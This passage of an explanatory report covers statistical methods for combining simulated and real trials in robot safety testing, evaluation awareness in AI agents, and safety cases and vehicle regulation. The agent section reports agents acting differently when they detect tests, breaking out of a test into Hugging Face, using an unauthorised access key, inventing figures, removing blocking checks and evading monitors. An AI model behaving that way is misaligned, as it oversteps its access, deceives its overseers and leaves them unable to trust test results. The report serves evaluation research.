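In another test, SureSim did not reduce the number of real trials needed. This test used only the three easier starting positions for the second policy, which then scored an average of 0.98 out of 1 in reality. The correlation between simulated and real scores was −0.05, and the differences between them varied twice as much as the real scores did. This experiment most resembles a safety test, because the robot rarely failed and the simulator couldn't predict when it would.

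The experiments also met the sampling requirement only approximately. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so the additional simulated objects came from a public library. In the test with all four starting positions, the second policy's simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the library objects, which lowers the estimate of its real score from about 0.83 to 0.78. If the library objects are harder than the real ones, that correction is an error. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the two sets are comparable, and they call for larger shared collections.

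The correction cannot fix a poor definition of success either. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses limited paired trials to calibrate simulated results, but it first makes the scoring stricter. According to the paper, standard benchmarks often report success rates above 95% for grasping an object. When the robot had to grasp the correct part of the object, the best policy tested succeeded 80% of the time. If the market-square trials count a crossing as successful whenever the robot reaches the other side, even an accurate success rate will include crossings in which it brushed against someone.

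### Weighting the simulator by its correlation

We can rewrite the company's estimate in a way that shows why it sometimes goes wrong. Write $\bar Y$ and $\bar f$ for the real and simulated success rates in the pairs, and $\bar f'$ for the success rate in the further simulations:

$$\hat\mu_\beta=\bar Y+\beta\,(\bar f'-\bar f)$$

With β = 1, this is the corrected average from before, 0.75 + (0.90 − 0.875) = 0.775. The simulated robot did slightly worse in the 40 pairs than in the other 2,000 crossings, which suggests that the pairs were harder than usual. If the real robot also does worse at harder crossings, its 75% is probably a little too low, and the company should raise its estimate. Otherwise, raising the estimate only adds noise.

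Statisticians call the simulated result a control variate when they use it like this, and they choose β to suit the data. With unlimited simulations, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(Y)-2\beta\,\text{Cov}(Y,f)+\beta^2\,\text{Var}(f)}{n}$$

The best choice is β = Cov(Y, f)/Var(f), which reduces the variance to $(1-\rho^2)\,\text{Var}(Y)/n$, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves up to 25% of the real trials, and a correlation of 0.9 saves up to 81%. For a limited number of simulations N, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that the variance is

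$$\frac{\text{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

The table gives the standard errors for the market square, again as normal approximations:

| Disagreements (only in simulation, only in reality) | Correlation | Real trials alone | β = 1 | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 1 | 0.48 | 0.068 | 0.063 | 0.060 |
| 10 and 5 | −0.22 | 0.068 | 0.095 | 0.067 |

In the second case, the best β is about −0.28, so the company would treat simulated success as weak evidence of real failure. With 40 pairs, a correlation of −0.22 could easily be due to chance, so setting β to zero and ignoring the simulator would be more sensible.

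Luo and colleagues report that simulation greatly reduced the number of real recordings needed to evaluate cars. They reconstructed recorded drives in a simulator and compared measures such as the car's smallest distance to another vehicle. For intersections, they had n = 138 paired recordings and N = 781 further simulations. The correlation between real and simulated distances was 0.995, and using the simulations cut the variance of the estimated average distance by 82.9%. Without simulation, they would have needed 807 real recordings to match this. A perfect simulator could have cut the variance by only 85%, because N/(N + n) was 0.85, so running more simulations would have helped more than improving the simulator.

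The same method barely helped with a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues measured how closely the robot followed speed commands in 200 paired trials. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.07, and the variance fell by only 0.3%. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a small network to predict the real result from the simulated result and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but left only 150 pairs for the estimate, and the variance was about 6% lower than with real trials alone. Luo and colleagues report that matching this would have taken 38% more real tests. That figure seems to leave out the pairs used for training, since a 6% lower variance is equivalent to only about 6% more tests.

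*Sim2Val*'s successor, *X4Val* (2026), avoids this waste by dividing the real data into several parts. It predicts the results in each part with a network trained on the others, so every real trial can contribute to the estimate. The method subtracts any bias in the predictions, so they only need to explain most of the variation in the real results.

The correlation between simulated and real results is usually lowest where a safety engineer needs it most. In the 1,000 paired trials described earlier, where the simulator missed 18 of the 20 real failures, it is only 0.08. Even unlimited simulation would therefore reduce the number of real trials needed by less than 1%. With β fixed at 1, unlimited simulation would make the standard error 36% larger than it would be with the real trials alone.

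Control variates also give less reliable confidence intervals than SureSim. Luo and colleagues estimate the variance from the pairs, and with few pairs that estimate can be too low. Badithela and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a known average. At some confidence levels, the control-variate intervals contained the true average less often than they should have, and adding simulated data made this worse.

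At very high confidence, the intervals are instead too wide to be useful. Luo and colleagues can turn a variance into an interval with Chebyshev's inequality, which makes few assumptions but extends the interval 4.5 standard errors either way at 95% confidence and 100 at 99.99%. At 99.99%, the interval for a success rate with a standard error of 0.06 would cover everything from 0 to 1. Luo and colleagues also say that their method concerns average performance, and that engineers still have to test rare outcomes and known kinds of failure.

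### Letting simulators set the stakes

The betting method introduced earlier uses simulators without pairing them with real trials. To find an interval for a success rate, Chen and Weng use one gambler for every possible value μ of that rate, each betting that μ is wrong. After a real result y, the gambler's money changes by the factor

$$1+\lambda\,(y-\mu)$$

where λ is the stake chosen before the trial. It is positive for a bet on success and negative for a bet on failure. The 95% interval runs from the lowest to the highest value of μ whose gambler has never turned one coin into 20.

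Simulators help to choose λ. If they predict a success rate m with variance v, the stake is

$$\lambda=\kappa\,\frac{m-\mu}{v+(m-\mu)^2}$$

Here κ, between 0 and 1, controls how aggressively the gambler bets, and a cap prevents bets that could lose everything. The company can use many simulators at once, and the method averages their predictions, giving more weight to those that have fitted the real results so far.

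For example, suppose the gambler bets against a success rate of 50%, with κ = 1. If the simulator predicts 90%, the stake is 0.4/(0.09 + 0.16) = 1.6. Each real success multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8 and each failure multiplies it by 0.2, so six successes in a row are enough to rule out 50%. If the simulator predicts 60%, the stake is 0.4, and ruling out 50% takes 17 successes in a row. If a poor simulator predicts 30%, the gambler bets on failure and loses money with every success.

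The interval is valid with any of these simulators. If the true success rate is 50%, a stake of 1.6 multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8 half the time and by 0.2 the other half, which averages to exactly 1. Any other stake also averages to 1, as long as the gambler chooses it before seeing the result. The gambler's expected money therefore stays at one coin, which guarantees the 5% limit on false rejections. As Chen and Weng point out in a short earlier note, *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026), the proof needs no assumptions about the simulators. Poor simulators can widen the interval but can't reduce its coverage, because only real results count as evidence.

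Chen and Weng tested the method on synthetic data and on three robots, including a humanoid that followed joystick commands and a four-legged robot that they hit with a swinging steel ball. Averaged over these tests, its intervals were 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods. They were 32.26% narrower with 30 or fewer real trials, and about 10% narrower with ten or fewer. These figures are averages over all nine methods, so they don't show the gain over the best one. They also leave out SureSim, which Chen and Weng could apply only to the humanoid, and the ordinary t-test, which sometimes gave narrower intervals but doesn't guarantee coverage.

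For two of the robots, Chen and Weng had only recorded results to work with, so their "simulators" were a bank of artificial probability distributions with various means and variances. Any narrowing there came from better-chosen stakes, not from knowledge of how the robot moves. For the humanoid, three versions of a physics simulator did about as well as the much larger artificial banks, and better when there were few trials.

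A simulator can help the gambler only by supplying good early estimates of the mean and variance, which the gambler would otherwise have to learn from real trials. This doesn't reduce the scatter of the real results, whereas good pairs of real and simulated trials can. A company whose simulator predicts individual crossings well should therefore probably use SureSim. If the company can't recreate real crossings in simulation, or doubts its simulator, betting is safer.

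### Assuming a limit on the gap

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, need no real trials, but their method requires an assumption about the simulator. The company has to name a number α and assume that the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by no more than α. It then calculates an upper bound from simulated trials, just as it would from real ones, and adds α:

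$$p_{\text{real}}\le\bar p_{\text{sim}}+\alpha$$

A million simulated encounters without a failure give an upper bound of 3 in a million on the simulated failure rate. To meet the city's limit of one failure in 10,000, the company would have to be sure that α is at most 97 in a million. Vincent and colleagues concede that choosing α may be difficult. They tested the method with a second simulation in place of the real robot, changing how much the robot's starting position varied. The bound held as often as the method guarantees whenever the difference in failure rates stayed within α.

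The company couldn't tell from the simulated data that its α was too small. Suppose the simulator leaves out brake failures and produces no other failures, while the real robot's brakes fail in one encounter in 1,000. No simulated test will show a failure, so the company will claim a failure rate below one in 10,000 every time. This bound will always be wrong, even though it is advertised as wrong at most 5% of the time. SureSim and the betting method don't have this weakness, because real results can correct the simulator's mistakes.

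Vincent and colleagues also show that when engineers calculate a bound for each of several policies and choose the policy with the lowest, that bound can be less likely to be valid. If they compare 50 equally good policies at 95% confidence, the chance that the lowest bound is valid can fall to $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. To restore 95% confidence, they have to calculate each bound at about 99.9%. For tests without failures, this raises the bound from 3/n to about 6.9/n.

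### Failures that no pair has shown

The city's safety condition concerns failures that are much rarer than a failed crossing of the market square. Let q be the probability that an encounter passes in simulation and fails in reality. A real failure must either fail in simulation too or belong to this group, so

$$p_{\text{real}}\le p_{\text{sim}}+q$$

More simulations improve only the estimate of $p_{\text{sim}}$, and measuring q takes real trials. If n randomly chosen pairs contain no such disagreement, q could still be as high as about 3/n by the zero-failure bound.

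Suppose the company runs 3,000 pairs and a million further simulations without a single failure. The bound on q is then 0.1%, and the bound on the simulated failure rate is 0.0003%. (Strictly, each bound needs slightly more than 95% confidence for their sum to hold at 95%.) The 3,000 real trials alone would have bounded the real failure rate at 0.1%. The company would still need about 30,000 real trials to reach the city's limit, with or without the million simulations.

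No method can get around this limit. Suppose one robot matches the simulator perfectly and another has a hidden fault that causes a failure with probability q. The simulations are identical for both, and with probability $(1-q)^n$ the fault doesn't appear in any of the n pairs, so those are identical too. A method that reports a bound below q whenever the data are clean will therefore be wrong about the faulty robot with at least that probability. By the zero-failure calculation, it can keep that probability to 5% only if it never reports a bound below about 3/n.

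The normal approximation hides this problem. When the simulated and real results agree in every pair, every difference $Y-f$ is zero, and the estimated variance of the correction is also zero. For the company's 3,000 pairs and million simulations, the formula gives a failure rate and a standard error of exactly zero. Safety claims that combine simulated and real trials should therefore use finite-sample intervals.

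The company can do better than 3/n only by assuming something about where disagreements occur. Suppose its engineers can argue that the real robot never stops more than half a metre closer to a pedestrian than the simulated one. It can then fail the city's test in reality only where the simulated robot stops less than a metre short. If such close calls make up a share r of all encounters, and n pairs chosen at random from among them contain no disagreement, the bound becomes

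$$q\le\frac{3r}{n}$$

With r = 2%, 600 clean pairs lower the bound to one in 10,000, the same as 30,000 pairs chosen from all encounters. Badithela and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, concentrating real trials where simulation and reality differ most.

The estimate depends mostly on this assumption, and the company can't test it with the 600 pairs, because none comes from an encounter in which the simulated robot stopped with plenty of room. The robot whose brakes are weak when its battery is full might stop 1.6 metres short in simulation and only 0.3 metres short on the street. To justify the assumption, the company would need bench tests of the brakes at every level of battery charge, and some real trials of encounters in which the simulated robot stops with room to spare.

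## Testing AI agents that may recognise a simulation

Testing a language model can change the behaviour that engineers want to measure, whereas a delivery robot's brakes work the same whether the pedestrian is a person or a dummy. Developers increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser, email or a command line. They first test the agents in simulated offices, code repositories and computer networks. The test environment is the source domain and deployment is the target domain, and an agent may behave differently depending on whether it classifies its environment as a test or as deployment.

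Suppose the delivery company has an agent that maintains its robots' software and must never switch off a safety check to get an update out on time. Engineers test the agent on a copy of the company's code, where a safety check keeps it from meeting an invented deadline. But every file in the copy has the same date, and there is no half-finished work from colleagues. The agent could tell from these details that it is being tested, even though they don't matter to the task.

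### How a cue creates a gap

Let x be everything about a task that bears on doing it properly, and let c be a cue that differs between tests and real work. Write v(x, c) for the probability that the agent breaks the rule. Even if the test tasks have exactly the same distribution as the real ones, the real violation rate differs from the tested one by

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[v(x,\text{real})\big]-\mathbb{E}_x\big[v(x,\text{test})\big]$$

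A more faithful model of x leaves this difference unchanged. Test results alone can't show whether the difference is zero or large, as with the two indistinguishable streets described earlier. Such a difference could arise without the agent understanding anything, for example if it happened to pick up a habit in training that invented-sounding company names trigger.

In practice, an agent may miss some tests and mistake some real work for a test. Suppose the company's agent breaks the rule in 1% of the tasks it takes for tests and 10% of those it takes for real work. It recognises 80% of tests and wrongly takes 5% of real tasks for tests. Its violation rates are then

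$$\text{test: } 0.8\times1\%+0.2\times10\%=2.8\%,\qquad \text{real: } 0.05\times1\%+0.95\times10\%=9.55\%$$

The 6.75-percentage-point gap equals the difference between the two shares (80% and 5%) times the difference between the two behaviour rates (10% and 1%). Engineers can therefore close it by training the agent to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, or by making the tests so realistic that the agent thinks it is being tested no more often than it does during real work.

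### Measuring whether a model recognises tests

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment" (alignment means behaving as its developers intend), and that this awareness affected how often it misbehaved. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) found that the frequency of such remarks in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's abilities, although that training included no alignment tests.

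The simplest measurement is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts. It reports the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one (0.5 is guessing). The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies scored higher than its predecessors. Scores also depended on how the question was worded, and questions chosen for one model lowered another's score by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. They assume that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

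Conventional tests can be much easier to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question.

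Researchers also search the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, for signs that it knows it is being tested. In the same study, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in an alignment test for 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of such tests, although it could identify nearly all of them when asked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore warns that the absence of such remarks is not evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

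The company therefore can't solve its problem by discarding every run in which the agent mentions a test. Suppose the agent mentions half of the tests it recognises. Of every 100 runs, the engineers keep 40 that the agent recognised as tests without saying so and 20 that it took for real work. The violation rate in these 60 runs is 4%, still less than half the real rate.

A third method examines the model's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of six models. For every model, the classifiers distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Anthropic uses internal readings in its system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, reviewers linked an internal sign of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of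 audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card contains little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

### Measuring the effect on behaviour

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar distinction. "Verbalized metagaming" means the model reasons in writing about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. "Oversight gaming" is the narrower case in which it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test result.

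One way to measure the effect is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one test environment saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced the share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the share barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. An explicit announcement is a much stronger cue than an odd file date, so the experiment shows that Fable 5.2 can respond to being told it is in a test, but it doesn't measure how much the model's ordinary test results differ from its behaviour in real use.

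Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. The model's system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and limited effects elsewhere. That could mean the model is less safe in real use than in tests. But checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

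The effect isn't universal. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's environments, o3 reasoned increasingly about oversight during training, yet its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it started. In another, which tests whether the model falsifies safety logs, later training cut falsification from 95.2% to 0.7% and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the test.

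### When agents behave worse in tests

An agent might also break rules because it takes the setting for a game without consequences. Suppose the company's agent has the opposite habit and breaks the rule in 10% of the tasks it takes for tests and 1% of those it takes for real. With the same detection rates, it breaks the rule in 8.2% of tests and 1.45% of real tasks, so most of the violations seen in testing would not occur in real use.

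Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

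The models' success depended more on what they thought the test measured than on whether they noticed they were being tested. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their input. The second guess would give them a reason to ignore a warning. Dividing cases only into "test" and "real" can therefore be too crude, because the same agent may behave better in one test than it would in real use, and worse in another. Hsu and Arnesen matched the test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample, but their results are more direct evidence about transfer than any experiment confined to tests.

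### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test went outside the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, as summarised in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the models had become focused on solving the test and tried to get information about it. This is different from mistaking a real company for part of a game, but in both cases the agents break into a real company.

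Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes six more incidents that OpenAI has since disclosed. One agent used an exposed access key without permission while looking for a county's earnings figures. When it failed to find them, it presented invented figures as genuine. Another agent had to cite a web page for its answer, so it published the answer online and cited that page.

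An AI agent with a network connection may do real damage during a test, whereas a simulated delivery robot can't hit a real person. The claim that the test environment is sealed off is therefore also a safety claim, and testers need to check it on the real network before the test begins.

OpenAI also used the incidents to build new tests. One, built after the Hugging Face attack, checks whether an agent given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so in 48% of cases, and its successor GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI cautions in the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. In an earlier post about long-running agents, OpenAI reported that models which improved on tests built from real incidents also behaved more safely in production. This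 is some evidence that such tests transfer.

### Replaying real work

Engineers can remove obvious clues from a test, such as identical file dates, but newer models detect subtler ones. According to Infobae, OpenAI says an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Engineers can also reuse real situations instead of inventing realistic ones.

Williams and colleagues removed identifying details from real conversations with an older model and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and a grading model counted the misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. On all three of their measures of evaluation awareness, the replayed conversations scored within a factor of 2.6 of real use.

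Replay correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less frequent in 84% of cases where its real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. OpenAI's older method uses conversations chosen because they had provoked misbehaviour before. Where both methods applied, replay was right in 92% of cases and the older method in 54%.

Predicting actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model in only 11 of 20 categories. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The error seems to have come mainly from a mismatch between the replay software and the real system, so a reality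 gap remained even though the replay used real conversations.

Replay is harder for agents because their actions have effects. An unreleased agent might delete real files during a test, so another language model has to make up what each tool returns. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They showed a judge model a real run and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original run, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

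That result is impressive, but a later model may notice what this judge missed. Matching average awareness also isn't enough if the agent recognises the few replayed tasks that offer a serious temptation. Replays are likely to miss very rare failures, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones. Replaying old conversations also may not reveal failures that depend on abilities the old agent lacked.

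### Limited deployment under watch

The company could instead give the agent real work with limited access and have someone check every change before it reaches a robot. Relatively few tasks are needed to expose a large gap between the agent's behaviour in tests and in real work. If it breaks the rule in 9.55% of real tasks, the probability of at least one violation in 50 of them is over 99%.

OpenAI used a similar arrangement for Astra. Its staff could use the model as a coding agent only after it had passed alignment tests and gone through an initial period of restricted use. A monitoring system covered all work in which the model used tools, and alerted people who could stop it.

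But an agent may also take monitoring as its cue to behave well. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model that behaves well only because it believes someone is watching would misbehave wherever it believes nobody is. If the agent knows that an engineer reviews every change, 50 tasks without misbehaviour are evidence only of how it behaves when its work is reviewed. Monitors can also miss misbehaviour. According to its system card, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, and it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating reasoning.

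### Tests as a search for failures

Simulated tests are still useful for finding out what an agent might do, which is easier than finding out how often it will do it. OpenAI recommends conventional tests for risks that are rare but severe, and replay for those that are common in real use. It also has other AI agents search for failures, and Infobae reports that these agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that the findings depend on the searching agents' resources and access, and don't show how common the failures are in real work.

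Engineers should take such a failure seriously even if the agent behaved badly only because it thought the setting was a game. The agent with that habit mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests and breaks the rule in 10% of those, or 0.5% of all real tasks. Its total violation rate on real tasks is 1.45%, so these mistakes account for about a third of the times it wrongly switches off a safety check on a real robot.

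## Assembling the evidence for release

By now the delivery company has braking measurements, a million simulated encounters, paired trials and weeks of street footage. To get its licence, it has to combine this evidence into a safety case that the city can check. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Engineers can't decide alone what counts as acceptable. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system is safe if that risk is below the level society tolerates in the given context. The report calls for engineers, companies, regulators and the public to discuss that level, because setting it too high endangers people and setting it too low holds back innovation. The tolerated level also differs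 between uses, even for the same aircraft in commercial and military service. In 2022, the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, someone who took one flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident.

The National Academies add that safety cases work only if the system operates in environments similar to those its designers considered. A safety case therefore has to state its conditions of use. It also has to cover two kinds of hazard, which the car industry addresses in separate standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken brake motor, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but can't handle a situation, such as a camera facing low sun.

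UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around the safety case. It calls for independent assessment and for indicators that show whether the argument still holds once the product is in use. It doesn't prescribe a number of test miles or a pass mark.

### A one-page case for the delivery robot

Here is a short version of the company's case, with invented results. It uses the limit agreed with the city earlier, one failure in 10,000 encounters. (A full case would add a much lower limit for hitting someone.)

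| Part | Content | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | At 95% confidence, at most 1 failure per 10,000 encounters | Agreement with the city |
| Conditions of use | Licensed pavements, up to 1.5 m/s, day and night, no ice, battery at most 90% full | Agreement; real braking tests for the battery limit |
| 1. Mix of encounters | Simulated pedestrians, surfaces and lighting occur as often as on the licensed streets | Real footage |
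| 2. Simulated failures | None in a million encounters, so at most 0.04 per 10,000 | Simulation |
| 3. Close calls | The simulated robot stops less than a metre short in 2% of encounters | Simulation |
| 4. Real close calls | The real robot passed 800 of these, drawn at random and staged with dummies, so they add at most 0.92 failures per 10,000 | Real trials |
| 5. All other encounters | The real robot never stops more than half a metre closer than the simulated one | Bench tests, 300 real stops, engineering judgement |
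| 6. Simulator | It predicts stopping distances well enough under these conditions | Code checks and real comparisons |
| 7. Faults | The robot stops safely if its camera, computer or a brake motor fails | Real tests with deliberate faults |
| Result | At most 0.96 failures per 10,000, if the other steps hold | Simulation and real trials |
| Remaining doubt | Step 5, and changes in the streets since the footage | Monitoring after release |

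The bounds in steps 2 and 4 each hold at 97.5% confidence, so their sum holds at 95%. At the pace of the test-track experiments described earlier, the 800 trials would take 16 working days, compared with 600 days for a claim based only on real trials.

A reviewer should examine step 5 most closely, because the saving depends on it. Even if none of the 300 real stops broke the half-metre assumption, it could still be wrong in 1% of such encounters, which is a hundred times the city's limit. The step therefore depends mainly on the engineers' understanding of the robot. Bench tests can show that the brakes respond as the simulator predicts, but they don't cover cases where the real camera misses a pedestrian.

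The company can reduce this doubt without exposing anyone to the robot's autonomous driving. An operator steers the robot past pedestrians, and engineers later check when the detector would have noticed each one. Showing that serious misses occur in no more than one in 10,000 encounters takes about 30,000 filmed encounters. Those possible misses would also count toward the limit that step 4 has nearly used up, so the company would need more staged trials.

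For a software agent, such as the one that maintains the robots' code, the case would also have to show that the agent behaves the same way when it doesn't think it is being tested.

### Checking the simulator for one purpose

Step 6 needs its own file. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles, describes what such a file should contain. The UN has been working on similar rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024), an entry on a website that indexes vehicle regulations, records a July 2024 proposal to turn UN safety guidelines into provisions on the credibility of virtual testing.

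The manufacturer begins by describing what the simulated test is for, the assumptions behind the models, how accurate the models have to be and why the remaining difference from reality is tolerable. The delivery company would write that it uses the simulator to predict stopping distances on dry and wet pavements. A simulator good enough for this may be useless for predicting whether pedestrians step aside.

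The delivery company then works out how much depends on the simulator. Under the EU regulation, whether a model needs a full assessment depends on how badly people could get hurt and how strongly simulated results influence the driving system. ASME's V&V 40, a 2018 standard for computer models of medical devices, similarly bases a model's risk on its influence on a decision and the consequences of a wrong decision, and calls for stronger evidence as that risk grows. A model that helps engineers choose which heart stent to test in the laboratory needs less support than one that replaces the laboratory test. Likewise, the company can search for defects with a rough simulator, but steps 2 and 3 of its case need a much better one.

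The next step is verification, which checks that the software correctly solves the equations its developers chose. The European Commission divides it into code verification, calculation verification and sensitivity analysis. Code verification looks for logical and numerical faults, while calculation verification estimates the numerical error in the results. For example, a simulator might advance in steps of 0.1 seconds and update the robot's speed before its position. If the robot brakes from 1.5 m/s at 3 m/s², this simulator gives a stopping distance of 0.30 metres, but the exact answer is 0.375 metres. Steps of 0.01 seconds give 0.37 metres. The longer steps understate the stopping distance by 7.5 centimetres, which makes the robot look safer than it is, even if the simulated grip is exactly right.

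Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs matter. On wet leaves, 10% more grip shortens the stop by 7 centimetres, while 10% more mass makes no difference as long as grip limits the braking. The company should therefore focus on measuring grip.

A comparison with physical tests reveals little about the company's models until it has checked them for numerical errors, because such an error could cancel out the effect of a wrong friction value. The regulation calls for manufacturers to show how simulated outcomes correlate with physical tests in the scenario concerned, and to record their acceptance thresholds and how they calibrated the models. The company should compare simulated and physical results on trials that it didn't use for calibration. It should also count the failures that the simulation missed, since a high correlation can hide them.

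The company has to carry the uncertainty in its measurements through to the result. Suppose it measures the deceleration on wet leaves as 1.5 ± 0.1 m/s² and the delay before braking as 0.1 ± 0.02 seconds. The first uncertainty shifts the stopping point by about 5 centimetres and the second by about 3. If the two are independent, they combine to $\sqrt{5^2+3^2}$, or about 6 centimetres. A simulated stop 0.55 metres short is then too close to the limit to count as a clear pass.

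The assessment ends by defining the conditions in which the simulator may support an approval. For the delivery company, these might be speeds up to 1.5 m/s and decelerations between 1.5 and 3.5 m/s². The company could still simulate ice to look for problems, but it couldn't count a simulated pass on ice as evidence for approval.

The regulation also has a requirement that is much harder to meet, which is that manufacturers choose enough validation scenarios that the simulator will perform the same way outside them. In the small-car experiments described earlier, a simulator that overstated one system's failures in one room understated them in another. No set of scenarios can completely rule out such a reversal, so it is safer to keep the approved conditions close to the tested ones.

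### What is in force in December 2026

As of early December, the EU regulation applies directly to manufacturers, but neither of the two sets of UN rules that governments voted on in 2026 is binding on them yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported the UN vote in June.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Physical tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, last amended in March 2026 | A minimum list of track and road tests, which simulation can't replace |
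| UN Regulation, provisionally No. 185 | Not in force; late January 2027 at the earliest | Depend on the vehicle and its safety case |
| UN Global Technical Regulation | Adopted, but needs national rules to take effect | Track and real-world tests besides virtual ones |

The UN forum for vehicle rules voted on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of draft Regulation 185. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating parties object within six months, and it won't bind those that object.

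The Global Technical Regulation belongs to a separate agreement. Each party has to implement it through its own rulemaking, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) record that the United States planned to publish the draft for public comment and that China was working on a more detailed national regulation.

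The EU regulation covers driverless passenger and goods vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in car parks. Approval tests can include simulation but can't consist only of simulation. The authority has to conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, leaving out those that don't apply to the vehicle's conditions of use. On a track, the vehicle has to avoid:

- a standing pedestrian, one who swerves in its lane, and one who crosses at 5 km/h, also with objects such as a ball or shopping bag nearby;
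- a cyclist at 15 km/h, including one whose path it crosses while turning right;
- a stationary obstacle that appears when the vehicle in front swerves away.

The vehicle also has to keep its lane for at least five minutes and avoid braking hard for a harmless object such as a manhole lid. Road tests cover junctions, traffic signs and roadworks. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, position and other test settings, which makes it harder to build a system that passes only the expected cases. The authority also checks how the vehicle responds to deliberately introduced faults.

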